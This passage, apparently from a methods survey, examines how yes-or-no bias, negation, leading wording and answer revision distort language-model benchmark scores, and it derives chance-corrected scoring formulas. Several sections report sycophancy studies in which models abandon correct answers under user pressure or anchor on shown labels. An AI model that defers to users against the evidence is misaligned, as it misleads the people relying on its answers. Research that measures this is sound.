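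The yes-or-no version doesn't separate response habits well because every offered option is correct, so a model that accepts every offer gets all the questions right. Without incorrect offers, a bias towards "yes" also can't be distinguished from overlooking the "not". Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "yes" to both questions in about 50% of pairs and "no" to both in 7%. The formula used for the AI judges gives a lean of 21 points towards "yes", but overlooked negation could account for some or all of it.

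### Wording that invites agreement

*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) studied questions that hint at the answer the user wants. It asked 106 models about 20 personal choices with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. For each choice, the models got a neutral question and two versions with a tag at the end: "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" The study used three wordings and offered both names in turn. The table shows how often the models said "yes" on average.

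| Wording of the neutral question | Neutral | "right?" | "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names listed first | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | 75% |

In every wording, nearly all the models agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?". Compared with the neutral question in the first row, "right?" raised agreement slightly in some older models and lowered it in many newer ones. The effect was +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and +7 for Claude 3 Haiku and −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer models had not become resistant to hints in general, though. "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" raised agreement in 105 of the 106 models, by 24 points on average. (A later section discusses how pressure from a user can push answers towards "no".)

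Offering both names cancels a model's preference between them, and comparing two versions of a question cancels any yes bias that is the same in both. Braun offered only one of the two labels, so a bias against that label could look like a reluctance to agree. A yes bias that changes with the tag would still affect Parikh's results, so a further test replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B. Of the 49 models that had clearly agreed less with "right?", 48 still agreed less. But most of the extra agreement disappeared in the models that had agreed more with "right?". For example, it fell from +32 to +4 points in MythoMax and from +24 to +6 in Phi-4.

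The letters therefore separate a tendency to say "yes" from a change in willingness to accept the option. They don't fully measure option adherence because no question negates the option, so they don't show whether a model that accepts Luna would also reject the claim that Luna is the worse choice. Only the rate of agreement is informative, because a "no" could also be a refusal to choose.

### Why the direction differs

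Models lean differently, even on the same questions. Hasan and colleagues found that some models leaned strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". In the moral stories used by Huang and colleagues, the size of the lean towards "no" depended on the particular combination of model and language, which accounted for 56% of the variation. A model's lean measured in English may therefore not hold in German.

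The answer format can hide a lean or create one. On Huang's moral dilemmas, where bias scores range from −1 to +1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91, almost entirely because it favoured the word "no" and the option listed last. GPT-5.6 Luna scored only −0.08, but when letters replaced "yes" and "no", it preferred the answer that affirmed the question by 0.42. That preference is still a form of yes bias, but it is for the meaning of "yes" rather than the word.

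A count of "yes" answers is also a poor measure of what a model accepted when the question was negative. Huang and colleagues read "yes" as agreement with the term in the question and compared each "yes" or "no" with the sentence it introduced. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to questions like "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" This problem weakens Braun's results for "don't you agree" and those of an earlier study by Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, which reworded 176 survey questions as "Wouldn't you agree that...?" and found shifts in both directions.

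Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to say "no" when they lack the knowledge to answer. Giving them relevant text or the option "I don't know" generally reduced this tendency, while asking them to reason step by step tended to increase it. The same model could therefore lean more toward "no" on a hard test than on an easy one.

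Training changes the lean as well. In Bhatt and Ivanova's tests, instruction-tuned models leaned less on average than their untuned counterparts. *RBCorr* (2026) reports the same pattern, and a moderate lean towards "no" on yes-or-no datasets in every model tested. But further training can also add a response habit. Parikh followed four openly documented models through their training. At the start, none agreed more with "maybe?" than with "right?", but by the end all four did, by 10 to 28 points. None developed the resistance to "right?" seen in newer commercial models, which may come from some other step in the commercial models' training.

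### Correcting for a lean that is not fixed

Subtracting one fixed lean from every answer can increase the lean instead of removing it. Without examples in the prompt, the Qwen, MPT and OLMo models leaned towards "yes" on COMPS and towards "no" on EWoK. A correction estimated on COMPS would push their EWoK answers further towards "no". The tester therefore has to estimate the lean separately for each model, dataset and prompt.

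Even a fresh estimate of yes bias can fail if it comes from affirmative questions alone. Suppose a model doesn't know the answers but accepts the offered option 73% of the time in either wording. Its log odds of "yes" are then 1 on affirmative questions and −1 on negated ones. A tester who sees only the affirmative questions will conclude that the model has a yes bias and subtract 1 from the log odds of "yes" everywhere. Acceptance then falls to 50% on affirmative questions, as intended, but on negated questions the log odds of "yes" drop to −2 and acceptance rises from 73% to 88%. If the model had instead had a yes bias of the same size, the correction would have brought both wordings to 50%.

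## Keeping the shown answer in revision questions

In a test of revision questions, the offer base rate is the accuracy of the shown answers, and a model that keeps all of them ends with the same accuracy it started with. Keeping every answer looks better or worse depending on which answers the tester counts.

### Final accuracy from four quantities

Let a be the initial accuracy, r the keep rate on right answers, w the keep rate on wrong answers, and f the chance that a changed wrong answer becomes right. If each question has only one right answer, changing it always produces an error, so:

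final accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)·(1 − w)·f

If a model always keeps the shown answer, r and w are both 1, so the second term is zero and the final accuracy is a.

Suppose a model has an initial accuracy of 0.80. It keeps 90% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and it corrects 70% of the wrong answers it changes. In 1,000 questions, it starts with 800 right answers and changes 80 of them to wrong ones. It also changes 120 of its 200 wrong answers and corrects 84 of those. Its final accuracy is 0.804.

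| Model | All questions | Initially right questions only | Initially right and wrong questions weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Revises selectively | 0.804 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Over all questions, the two models are almost tied. A tester would need about 41,000 questions before a gain of 0.4 points reached two standard errors, because so many answers change in both directions. If the tester keeps only the questions whose initial answer was right, revision can only do harm, so no model can beat one that never revises. The last column averages the accuracies on the two kinds of question, which are 0.90 and 0.42 for the selective model. This is the same formula with *a* = 1/2.

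The selective model's gain also depends on its initial accuracy. It changes 10% of right answers to wrong ones and corrects 42% of wrong answers, so gains and losses balance at an initial accuracy of 0.42 ÷ (0.42 + 0.10), or about 0.81. An initial accuracy of 0.60 would rise to 0.71, while one of 0.90 would fall to 0.85.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, published a shorter form of the formula that treats (1 − w)·f as a single quantity. They call this quantity, the share of wrong answers repaired, the Critique Score, and they call the keep rate on right answers the Confidence Level. On a yes-or-no test, f is 1 because leaving the wrong answer means giving the right one, so the keep rate on wrong answers is 1 minus the Critique Score.

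Their results for BoolQ show that final accuracy can reveal little about how a model revises its answers. DeepSeek 7B Chat kept 98.8% of its right answers and 98.8% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy went from 57.8% to 57.6%. GPT-3.5 Turbo kept 75.7% of its right answers but only 41.2% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy went from 68.5% to 70.3%. The gap between the two keep rates (the discrimination, which a later section covers) was zero for DeepSeek and 34.5 points for GPT-3.5, yet neither model's accuracy changed by more than two points.

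*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the formula to repeated rounds of revision by treating the two rates as constant. If some wrong answers become right and some right answers become wrong, accuracy then moves towards the break-even point from any starting level. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, the rates that Yang and colleagues measured imply a limit of about 84% for Llama 3 8B and 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. After one round, Llama 3 8B had risen from 71.0% to 78.1%, while GPT-4 Turbo had fallen from 93.6% to 92.1%. GPT-4 Turbo lost accuracy only because it started above its limit, which is the higher one. The 2025 paper reports evidence that the rates stay constant, though one might expect wrong answers that survive several rounds to be harder to correct.

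### The same answers under different weights

Yang and colleagues also tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B. One repeated the question, one encouraged confidence in correct answers, and one instructed the model to look for errors. The table gives the BoolQ results. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, except for the 64.8%, which the paper reports.

| Prompt | Initially right questions only | All questions | Equal weights |
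|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 86.0% | 64.8% | 57.9% |
| Encourage confidence | 96.1% | 63.2% | 52.5% |
| Look for errors | 54.6% | 57.5% | 58.5% |
| Never revise (for comparison) | 100% | 62.3% | 50.0% |

The best prompt depends on the scoring method. The error-seeking prompt scores slightly higher when both kinds of question count equally, but in practice it would have lowered the model's accuracy by almost five points.

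To compare models with different starting points, Yang and colleagues proposed a Relative Self-correction Score, which places the final accuracy between a lower bound of a² and an upper bound of 2a − a²:

score = (final accuracy − a²) ÷ (2a − 2a²)

A model whose accuracy doesn't change always scores 0.5, so a model that always keeps the shown answer scores 0.5. The selective model in the worked example scores 0.51. On GSM8k, Llama 3 8B scores 0.67 and GPT-4 Turbo scores 0.37. The score only rescales the change in accuracy, so a model that changes nothing scores the same as one that makes as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

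Newer models do a good deal of both. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their own answers without outside feedback. The rates below are calculated from the published shares of answers that went from wrong to right, from right to wrong, and so on. SAT problems require finding values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) is a set of expert-level questions. The BBEH and HLE rows cover multiple-choice questions.

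| Model and test | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy | Right answers kept | Wrong answers repaired | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 99% | 68% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH | 39.0% | 42.8% | 92% | 11% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 62% | 20% | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 20.0% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

Claude Haiku 4.5's score on BBEH changed by half a point after revision, although about a quarter of its answers switched between right and wrong. Revision worked best on SAT, where a model can check a proposed solution much more easily than it can find one.

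The HLE row shows a weakness of equal weighting. DeepSeek V3.1 improved its accuracy by half, yet its equal-weight score is 27%, far below the 50% it would have scored by never revising. The score is low because the model kept few of its right first answers, even though it had few to begin with. Equal weighting avoids rewarding a model for keeping every answer when most first answers are right, but it rewards this when most are wrong.

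These figures don't show how often the models kept a wrong answer, because an answer that was wrong both times may have stayed the same or changed to a different wrong answer. Stav and colleagues did track the changes in the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### When the evidence changes

A tester can also make revision necessary by changing the facts. *Belief Revision* (Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset, Belief-R, for this purpose. A typical item first states that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. The model should conclude that she will study late. A third premise adds that if the library stays open, she will study late. Most people take this as an extra requirement and conclude that she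 may or may not study late. If the third premise is instead about having textbooks to read, the original conclusion stands.

BREU (Belief Revision Evaluation Understudy) is the unweighted average of two accuracies, one for items where the conclusion should change and one for items where it should stay. It groups items by whether the right answer changed, whereas the previous tables group them by whether the model's first answer was right.

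A model that always repeats the correct first conclusion gets a BREU of 50%, as does a model that always answers "may or may not". Their ordinary accuracy would be 38% and 62%, respectively, because the correct answer changes on 1,074 items and stays the same on 670.

The study tested about 30 then-current models. Most of the smaller ones scored close to 0% on the items that required changing the answer. The best BREU was only about 50%, no higher than a model would get by always keeping the answer or always changing it. Models that did better on the items that required a change usually did worse on those that required keeping the answer, and asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

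*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. Each episode makes one small edit to a set of premises, such as removing a supporting fact or adding an irrelevant one. Inertia is the share of episodes in which the model repeats its old answer although the right answer has changed. Over-flip is the share in which it changes its answer although it should not. Both measures are calculated only from episodes in which the model's first answer was correct. A model that always keeps its first answer has an inertia of 1 and an over-flip of 0, so reporting both measures makes this habit visible.

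Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B both had an inertia of 0.60 and an over-flip of 0, while Phi-4-mini had 0.20 and 0.10. The smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, scored better than the larger Qwen3 models, with an inertia of 0.40 and an over-flip of 0, because it answered "Uncertain" to every revised question and some of those answers happened to be right. Dhanda therefore also reports how often a model abstains. The two smallest Qwen models were tested on only 30 items each and the others on 20, so an over-flip of 0.10 can mean one changed answer in ten. The results illustrate the measures but are weak evidence for ranking the models.

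Models can also change answers they should keep. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, told ten open-weight models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had it, the one with the highest score. They then withdrew the chosen candidate's priority. Sometimes that candidate also had the highest score, so the right choice stayed the same. The models answered essentially every first question correctly. After the withdrawal, they were right 93.1% of the time when the answer should have changed, but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. The models seemed to discard the conclusion along with the reason for it. Writing out brief reasoning raised the 46.7% to 74.5%.

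The two larger Qwen models in Dhanda's study failed in the opposite direction when an edit removed a supporting fact, possibly because Dhanda presented a revised set of premises, whereas Park and colleagues left the original text in place and said that part of it no longer applied. Whatever the reason, if a test contains only one kind of case, a model can score well through a habit that suits that kind.

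### Comparing a kept answer with a fresh draw

A model that keeps 90% of its answers may favor them because it already gave them, or it may give the same answer whenever it is asked. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separate these explanations in a large study of sycophancy, a model's undue deference to its user. They replay a transcript containing a question, a committed answer and one line from a user, then ask for an answer again. A matched control omits only the user's line. They measure the line's effect as the share of answers that change with it minus the share that change without it.

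The study ran about 760,000 such replays on eleven commercial models, using 240 short moral stories and a set of arithmetic problems with known answers. The committed answer was usually the model's own, but in some conditions the researchers planted it. Most of the user's lines either asserted the opposite verdict or disputed the answer without proposing another. Models differed in which of these affected them more. GPT-5-mini changed its moral verdicts 38.1 percentage points more often than in the control when a fairly confident user asserted the opposite, but 4.7 points more often when the user just doubted the answer. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7.

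The control measures how often a model changes its answer without any pressure. Huang and Zhang compare this with a "memoryless redraw", a second answer that ignores the first. Suppose a model judges an action wrong in 15 of 21 separate attempts. A redraw would change a committed "wrong" 29% of the time and a committed "acceptable" 71% of the time. If the model changes its answer less often than these rates, the committed answer is making the model more likely to repeat it.

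On the moral stories, the models changed their own committed answers far less often than a redraw would have differed from them. On the hardest arithmetic problems they attempted, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed between 0% and 1.1% of their answers, while a redraw would have differed 27% to 41% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26%, still below its redraw rate.

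Models also kept planted answers. The table pools moral verdicts from nine models, on the side that a model seldom chose for itself, with no pressure from a user. The percentages for the committed answers are calculated from the published differences.

| Committed answer | Changed | Share of the redraw rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (memoryless redraw) | 79% | 1.00 |
| Planted verdict without reasons | 42% | 0.53 |
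| Planted verdict with the model's own kind of rationale | 31% | 0.40 |
| The same with a rationale twice as long | 29% | 0.37 |
| The model's own rare answer | 33% | 0.42 |

These are stories on which the model sometimes gave one verdict and sometimes the other. Over all 240 stories, most of which the models judged firmly, the planted answers retained 0.75 to 0.88 of the redraw rate, so their effect was much weaker. Adding a rationale also helped less when a user pushed against the verdict a model normally gave, reducing the effect of the user's line by only 3.1 points on average.

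The redraw also helps check the accuracy scores. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right and ignores its first answer, it scores 0.80 on all questions, on initially right ones and with equal weights. On the last measure it beats the selective model's 0.66, even though it doesn't use the answer it is supposed to review. If the model instead always gets the same 80% of questions right and the rest wrong, a redraw gives the same scores as always keeping. The tester needs repeated draws for each question to tell these cases apart.

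Redraws also make a flip harder to interpret. When Huang and Zhang committed models to answers those models rarely gave, most readily went back to their usual answers, almost regardless of what the user said. Such a change is largely a return to the model's usual answer, though it may look like deference to the user.

For the arithmetic problems, the researchers therefore calculated how much more often models abandoned wrong answers than right ones, and averaged the result over problems a model usually got right and problems it usually got wrong. This cancels the pull towards the usual answer, provided that the pull is equally strong in both groups. When a fairly confident user disagreed, the difference was +51.1 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and −16.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation, while Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any work and gave up right answers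 more often than wrong ones. (Yes-or-no questions add a shift towards "no" under pressure, which a later section takes up.)

### Resisting pressure and refusing correction

A low rate of change under pressure is desirable only if the model still accepts valid corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this by adding a claim about the answer to multiple-choice questions. Sometimes the user made the claim, and sometimes the prompt attributed it to a reliable authority, for example a textbook, an expert or the result of a lookup. In half of the questions, the model had first answered incorrectly and the claim named the right answer, while in the other half the model had first answered correctly and the claim was wrong.

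Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 27% of the time, a gap of 6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time and the trustworthy source's answer 98% of the time, a gap of 20 points. Opus 5 barely distinguished between the two sources, although it looks much more robust when only the user's answers are considered.

These adoption rates don't show which model ended up more accurate. If a model adopts right and wrong claims equally often, it loses as many correct answers as it gains and ends at 50% accuracy, whether it adopts 21% of the claims or 98%.

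Models that resist everyone may just be more confident in their own answers, so the researchers tested each model with different prompts. Telling models to resist the user's opinions also made them less likely to follow trustworthy sources, even though the instructions mentioned only the user. The reductions in following users and in following trustworthy sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open-weight ones. In two open-weight models, the researchers set 1,000 weights that supported sycophantic answers to zero. This hardly changed general performance, but the models accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources.

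Shapira and colleagues argue that a revision is justified if the evidence available at the time supports it, whether or not the new answer is right. The accuracy formula doesn't measure justification, so it credits a model with repairing an answer when it follows an unsupported hint that happens to be right, and penalises a model for relying on a normally reliable source that happens to be wrong.

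Seeing its earlier answer can make a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then let it choose again. For the second choice, its first answer was either visible or replaced by "xx". The model also saw advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank.

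Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With opposing advice, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%, respectively. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the advice was blank, although the researchers had chosen the difficulty so that about a quarter of first answers would be wrong. Hiding the answer and giving blank advice serves much the same purpose as Huang and Zhang's redraw, since the model gets no new information and cannot see its first answer.

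Gemma responded to the adviser's stated accuracy to a similar degree whether or not it could see its own answer. Seeing the answer therefore seems to have made it less likely to change in general, without making it noticeably better at choosing which advice to follow. When the researchers asked which of two numbers was even and planted the wrong answer, Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers, so it was not merely copying what it was shown. It still kept about a quarter of the planted errors on a task that it could do perfectly, though some of those trials included advice that supported the error.

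A similar problem affects models that check earlier judgments. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 recheck 441 decisions a smaller model had made about whether messages complied with a company's rules. For the 222 decisions that were wrong, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when the earlier label was hidden, but only 11.3% when it was shown.

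For the other 219 cases, whose original labels were right, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. Its accuracy fell from 76.3% without a label to 68.5%. It switched to the wrong label in 17 (10.2%) of the 167 cases it had judged correctly without one. A warning to ignore the earlier label removed this loss of accuracy. In the cases whose original labels were wrong, however, GPT-4.1 still made fewer corrections when it saw the label with the warning than when it saw no label (22.5% against 29.7%).

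Every label that GPT-4.1 saw in this experiment was wrong, so the offer base rate was zero and favouring the label could only lower accuracy. In ordinary use about half of the original labels would have been right, and the same tendency would have helped with some of those. The experiment shows that visible labels influence the judge, but not their net effect on accuracy. The prompt also said that the item was a revision and gave an attempt number, so the label may not explain the whole effect.

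A model can resist pressure and still accept correction. When Yang and colleagues trained models on some examples that began with right answers and others that began with wrong ones, the models got better at both keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones. Prompts alone usually improved one of these abilities but worsened the other.

### Why some tests use only right first answers

Leaving out questions that a model first gets wrong isolates capitulation, which many studies of sycophancy set out to measure. If a model answers correctly and then switches to a wrong answer that a user asserts without evidence, the switch is clearly a failure, and the user's pressure is the obvious explanation. A switch from a wrong first answer could be deference, a correction or another guess. Shapira and colleagues exclude these questions in most of their experiments and include them only when they want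 to measure useful corrections.

The selection still needs a control without pressure. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right would get 20% of its initially right answers wrong in a fresh draw, and a tester without a control would count these as capitulation. Always taking the model's most probable answer removes most of this random variation, though a small change of wording can still alter the result.

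A revision test also needs some questions on which keeping the shown answer is wrong. In *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) select questions that the model first answers correctly, so they do not test whether it corrects wrong first answers. But they ask each question under six conditions. In one, a user asserts a wrong answer and the model should keep its own. In another, the prompt includes a passage that supports a different answer and instructs the model to follow it. A model that never revises fails this second condition, although it passes the first.

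A third condition combines the two, with the user and the passage supporting different answers. This shows whether the model keeps its original answer, follows the user or follows the passage. Qwen3.5 9B followed the passage in 44.0% of these cases and the user in 22.5%. He and colleagues then reduced the model's attention to the user's claim and increased its attention to the passage, which raised the first figure to 58.2% and lowered the second to 5.5%. By subtraction, the share of cases in which it followed neither, mostly by keeping its original answer or giving another wrong one, rose from 33.5% to 36.3%. The net improvement therefore came from less deference to the user.

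## Formulas that subtract a chance baseline

Most corrections for guessing have the same form. They subtract the chance baseline, then rescale the result so that a perfect score is still 1:

corrected score = (score − baseline) ÷ (1 − baseline)

A score equal to the baseline becomes 0 and a lower one becomes negative. The lowest possible value is −0.33 for a baseline of 0.25 and −1 for a baseline of 0.50.

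If a model knows a share k of the answers and gets a share E of the rest right through some habit, its score is k + (1 − k)E. Subtracting E leaves k(1 − E), and dividing by 1 − E leaves k. The correction therefore gives exactly the share of answers the model knows, provided that the tester uses the value of E for this model's habit.

The earlier example of 100 negated pairs shows how much that condition matters. Each model knows 60 of the pairs and doesn't know the other 40. Half of the offered options are correct, both across all 100 pairs and among those 40.

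| Habit on the 40 unknown pairs | Pair accuracy | Corrected, baseline 0 | Corrected, baseline 0.25 | Corrected, baseline 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say "yes" | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| Flip a coin for each question | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Accept the offer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

The baseline that gives the right answer of 0.60 is different for each habit. A model that knows nothing and accepts every offer has a pair accuracy of 0.50. Correcting that with the usual coin-flip baseline of 0.25 gives a score of 0.33, as if the model knew a third of the pairs.

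Subtracting the same baseline from every model's score can't change how the models rank on a single test. The subtraction matters when a tester interprets the result as an amount of knowledge, or averages tests with different baselines. A baseline calculated from each model's own answers can also change the ranking.

### Uniform guessing

The oldest version is formula scoring, which comes from school examinations. It takes the number of right answers and subtracts the number of wrong answers divided by k − 1, where k is now the number of options per question. On 100 questions with four options each, a student who guesses every answer gets about 25 right and 75 wrong, for a score of about 25 − 75/3 = 0.

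If the student answers every question, formula scoring gives the same result as the general formula with a baseline of 1/k, multiplied by the number of questions. The two differ only for blanks, which score 0 under formula scoring but count as wrong answers, worth −1/(k − 1) each, when plain accuracy is corrected.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested formula scoring, which it calls "negative marking", on 31 language models. The prompt let the models abstain, and the rankings stayed close to those from plain accuracy. This is expected when models seldom abstain, because the two scores must give the same order when there are no blanks. The models rarely abstained on the two easier benchmarks. Strong GPT-5 models rarely abstained in general, while Command-R+ often did.

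For yes-or-no questions, k is 2 and the formula becomes rights minus wrongs. It works badly when the answer key is unbalanced. If "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions, a model that always answers "yes" gets 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, the same as a model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and guesses at random on the rest. Adding the negation of every question balances the key and lowers the score for always answering "yes" to 0. But if 80% of the offered options are correct, a model that accepts every option, answering "yes" to the affirmative question and "no" to its negation, still gets 0.60.

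Uniform guessing can also be too weak a baseline. *FactoryBench* (2026) asks models about sensor recordings from industrial robots and corrects scores for chance separately for each answer format. The baseline is 1/k for a question with one right answer among k options, and 1/2 for a set of four true-or-false statements. It is 1/4 for putting four items in order, because a random order places one item correctly on average.

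The chance baseline takes more work to calculate for numerical answers. An answer earns full credit if it is within a margin m of the true value, and half credit if it is farther away but within 2m. The full-credit zone is 2m wide, and the two half-credit zones have a combined width of 2m. If guesses are spread evenly over a range of width R, the expected score is therefore (2m + m)/R, or 3m/R. Setting m to R/12 makes this 1/4.

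As a check, the benchmark's designers ran a simple baseline that uses linear regression for numbers and random choice for everything else. Its corrected score should have been near 0, but it was 37.2% on questions that ask for a signal's future path. Sensor signals change gradually, so a guess that continues the recent trend falls within the margin far more often than a random guess from the whole range.

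Working backwards gives a raw score of about 0.53 for the simple method on those questions. A model with a raw score of 0.70 would get a corrected score of 0.60 against uniform guessing, but only 0.36 against the simple method. The designers kept the margin so results would stay comparable with earlier ones, and published the baseline's scores next to the models'.

The choice also affects whether a model's score appears to reflect any knowledge. On questions about a robot's current state, GPT-5.1 scored 3.2% after the correction, slightly better than uniform guessing, while the simple method scored 4.3%.

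### When agreement always means "yes"

A fixed baseline of 1/2 can miss a yes bias completely. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something with a stated property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then asked each model whether its own output had that property. Two of their twelve tests use multiple-choice questions, with baselines of 1/5 and 1/4. The other ten end in a yes-or-no question and have a baseline of 1/2.

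In all ten tests, "yes" counts as agreement, even when the model has deliberately written an invalid example, because the second question is then whether the example is invalid. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore score 1 on these tests for both raw and corrected agreement.

The models agreed that their valid examples were valid 94% of the time, but that their deliberately incomplete explanations were incomplete only 46% of the time, so they were not saying "yes" to everything. The corrected scores were 0.89 and −0.08. The simple average of the published rates over the ten tests is 83%, and nothing in the design shows how much of that comes from a readiness to say "yes". Using the models' own yes-rates as baselines wouldn't help, because the yes-rate and the agreement rate are the same number here, so every corrected score would be 0.

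This uncertainty affects the paper's main finding, that models with higher corrected agreement tended to repeat more of a set of doctor-confirmed medical mistakes, even after controlling for their scores on a medical benchmark. Mancoridis and Hitzig interpret the agreement as steady use of concepts, but they say more work is needed to separate it from "endorsement bias", a tendency to respond affirmatively. Some of the association could come from that bias.

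### The best constant policy

A stricter correction subtracts the score of the best strategy that ignores the content of the questions. On negated pairs, that strategy accepts every offer if most are correct and rejects every offer if most are incorrect. Its item accuracy and pair accuracy both equal the larger of b and 1 − b, where b is the offer base rate.

When half of the offers are correct, the baseline is 0.50. Accepting everything and rejecting everything both get a corrected pair accuracy of 0, as they should. Coin flips get −0.50 and constant "yes" answers get −1. A negative value means that a model's answering habit scores lower than the best constant policy, not that the model knows less than one that scores 0.

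The correction never gives credit to a constant policy, but when the offers are unbalanced it also removes a good deal of credit for real knowledge. If 80% of the offers are correct, the baseline is 0.80. A model that knows 60% of the pairs and guesses consistently on the others also has a pair accuracy of 0.80, so its corrected score is 0. A model that knows 80% of the pairs has a pair accuracy of 0.90 and a corrected score of 0.50.

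Hasan and colleagues mostly avoid this by giving valid and invalid conclusions equal weight within each of the two accuracies used for their competence floor. A model that accepts every conclusion therefore has a floor of exactly 0.50, whereas pooling the questions would give the 0.77 calculated earlier. Answering by coin flip also gives 0.50.

We can apply the general formula to the floor because 0.50 is the baseline for both coin flips and option adherence. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, had a floor of 0.675, which the formula converts to 0.35. Qwen3 0.6B answered "yes" to nearly everything and still had an overall accuracy of 54.8%. Rights minus wrongs would convert that accuracy to +0.10, while the general formula converts the model's floor of 0.095 to −0.81.

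### Baselines for revision questions

In a revision test, a model that keeps every shown answer ends with its initial accuracy a. With that as the baseline, the general formula becomes:

corrected gain = (final accuracy − a) ÷ (1 − a)

The selective model in the earlier example, which went from 0.80 to 0.804, gets 0.02. DeepSeek V3.1, which went from 78.6% to 92.7% on logical formulas, gets 0.66. GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 93.6% to 92.1% on school mathematics becomes −0.23, because so little room was left above its initial accuracy. (On a yes-or-no test with an initial accuracy below 0.50, changing every answer would be the better constant policy, and the baseline would be 1 − a.)

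If a test includes only questions that the model first answered correctly, the baseline is 1 and the correction divides by zero.

A scheme from education called "answer until correct" gives partial credit for revised answers. In the version that *Check The Scoreboard* tests, the model answers a multiple-choice question and tries again each time the tester says it is wrong. Its score is (r − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of options at the start and r is the number left when it picks the correct one, including the correct one. With four options, the score is 1 for success on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth.

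Random guessing without repeats averages 0.50, whatever the number of options. A corrected version could subtract that baseline, but this would not remove the effect of a habit of changing answers. Suppose two models get 60% of four-option questions right at first and have no information about the answers to the rest. One repeats its wrong answer every time, gets no credit for those questions, and scores 0.60. The other picks at random from the remaining options and scores 0.60 + 0.40/3, or about 0.73.

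The second model does better because the tester asks for a revision only after a wrong answer. In the terms of a revision test, the offer base rate is 0, and changing is always right. Stronger GPT models changed their answers readily, while weaker ones struggled to. The scheme can therefore show whether a model responds to correction, but not whether it would also have abandoned right answers. Its rankings still often matched users' preferences in LLM Arena, a site where people vote on models' responses, better than the other schemes' rankings did.

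### Expected consistency from a model's yes-rate

The chance baseline for consistency should reflect how often the model says "yes". Suppose the model answers "yes" to each question with probability q, independently of its other answer in the pair. Both answers are "yes" with probability q² and both are "no" with probability (1 − q)². Paraphrases should get the same answer, so their expected consistency is q² + (1 − q)².

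For a negated pair, the compatible answers are "yes" followed by "no" and "no" followed by "yes", each with probability q(1 − q). The expected consistency is therefore 2q(1 − q).

| Share of "yes" answers, q | Expected consistency, paraphrases | Expected consistency, negated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 |

A fixed baseline of 0.50 would be misleading whenever q is far from 0.5. At q = 0.9, it would give this model +0.64 on paraphrases and −0.64 on negated pairs, although the model's behavior is the same on both. The baselines in the table give 0 in both cases.

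Jiang and Zhai use the formula for paraphrases. They calculate q from all of a model's answers at each problem size, correct the consistency at that size, and average the results over sizes. In their test about people in a row, Qwen3.5-9B was consistent on 75.3% of pairs when the row had eight names. Its average corrected consistency over nine row lengths, from four names to 1,024, was 0.00.

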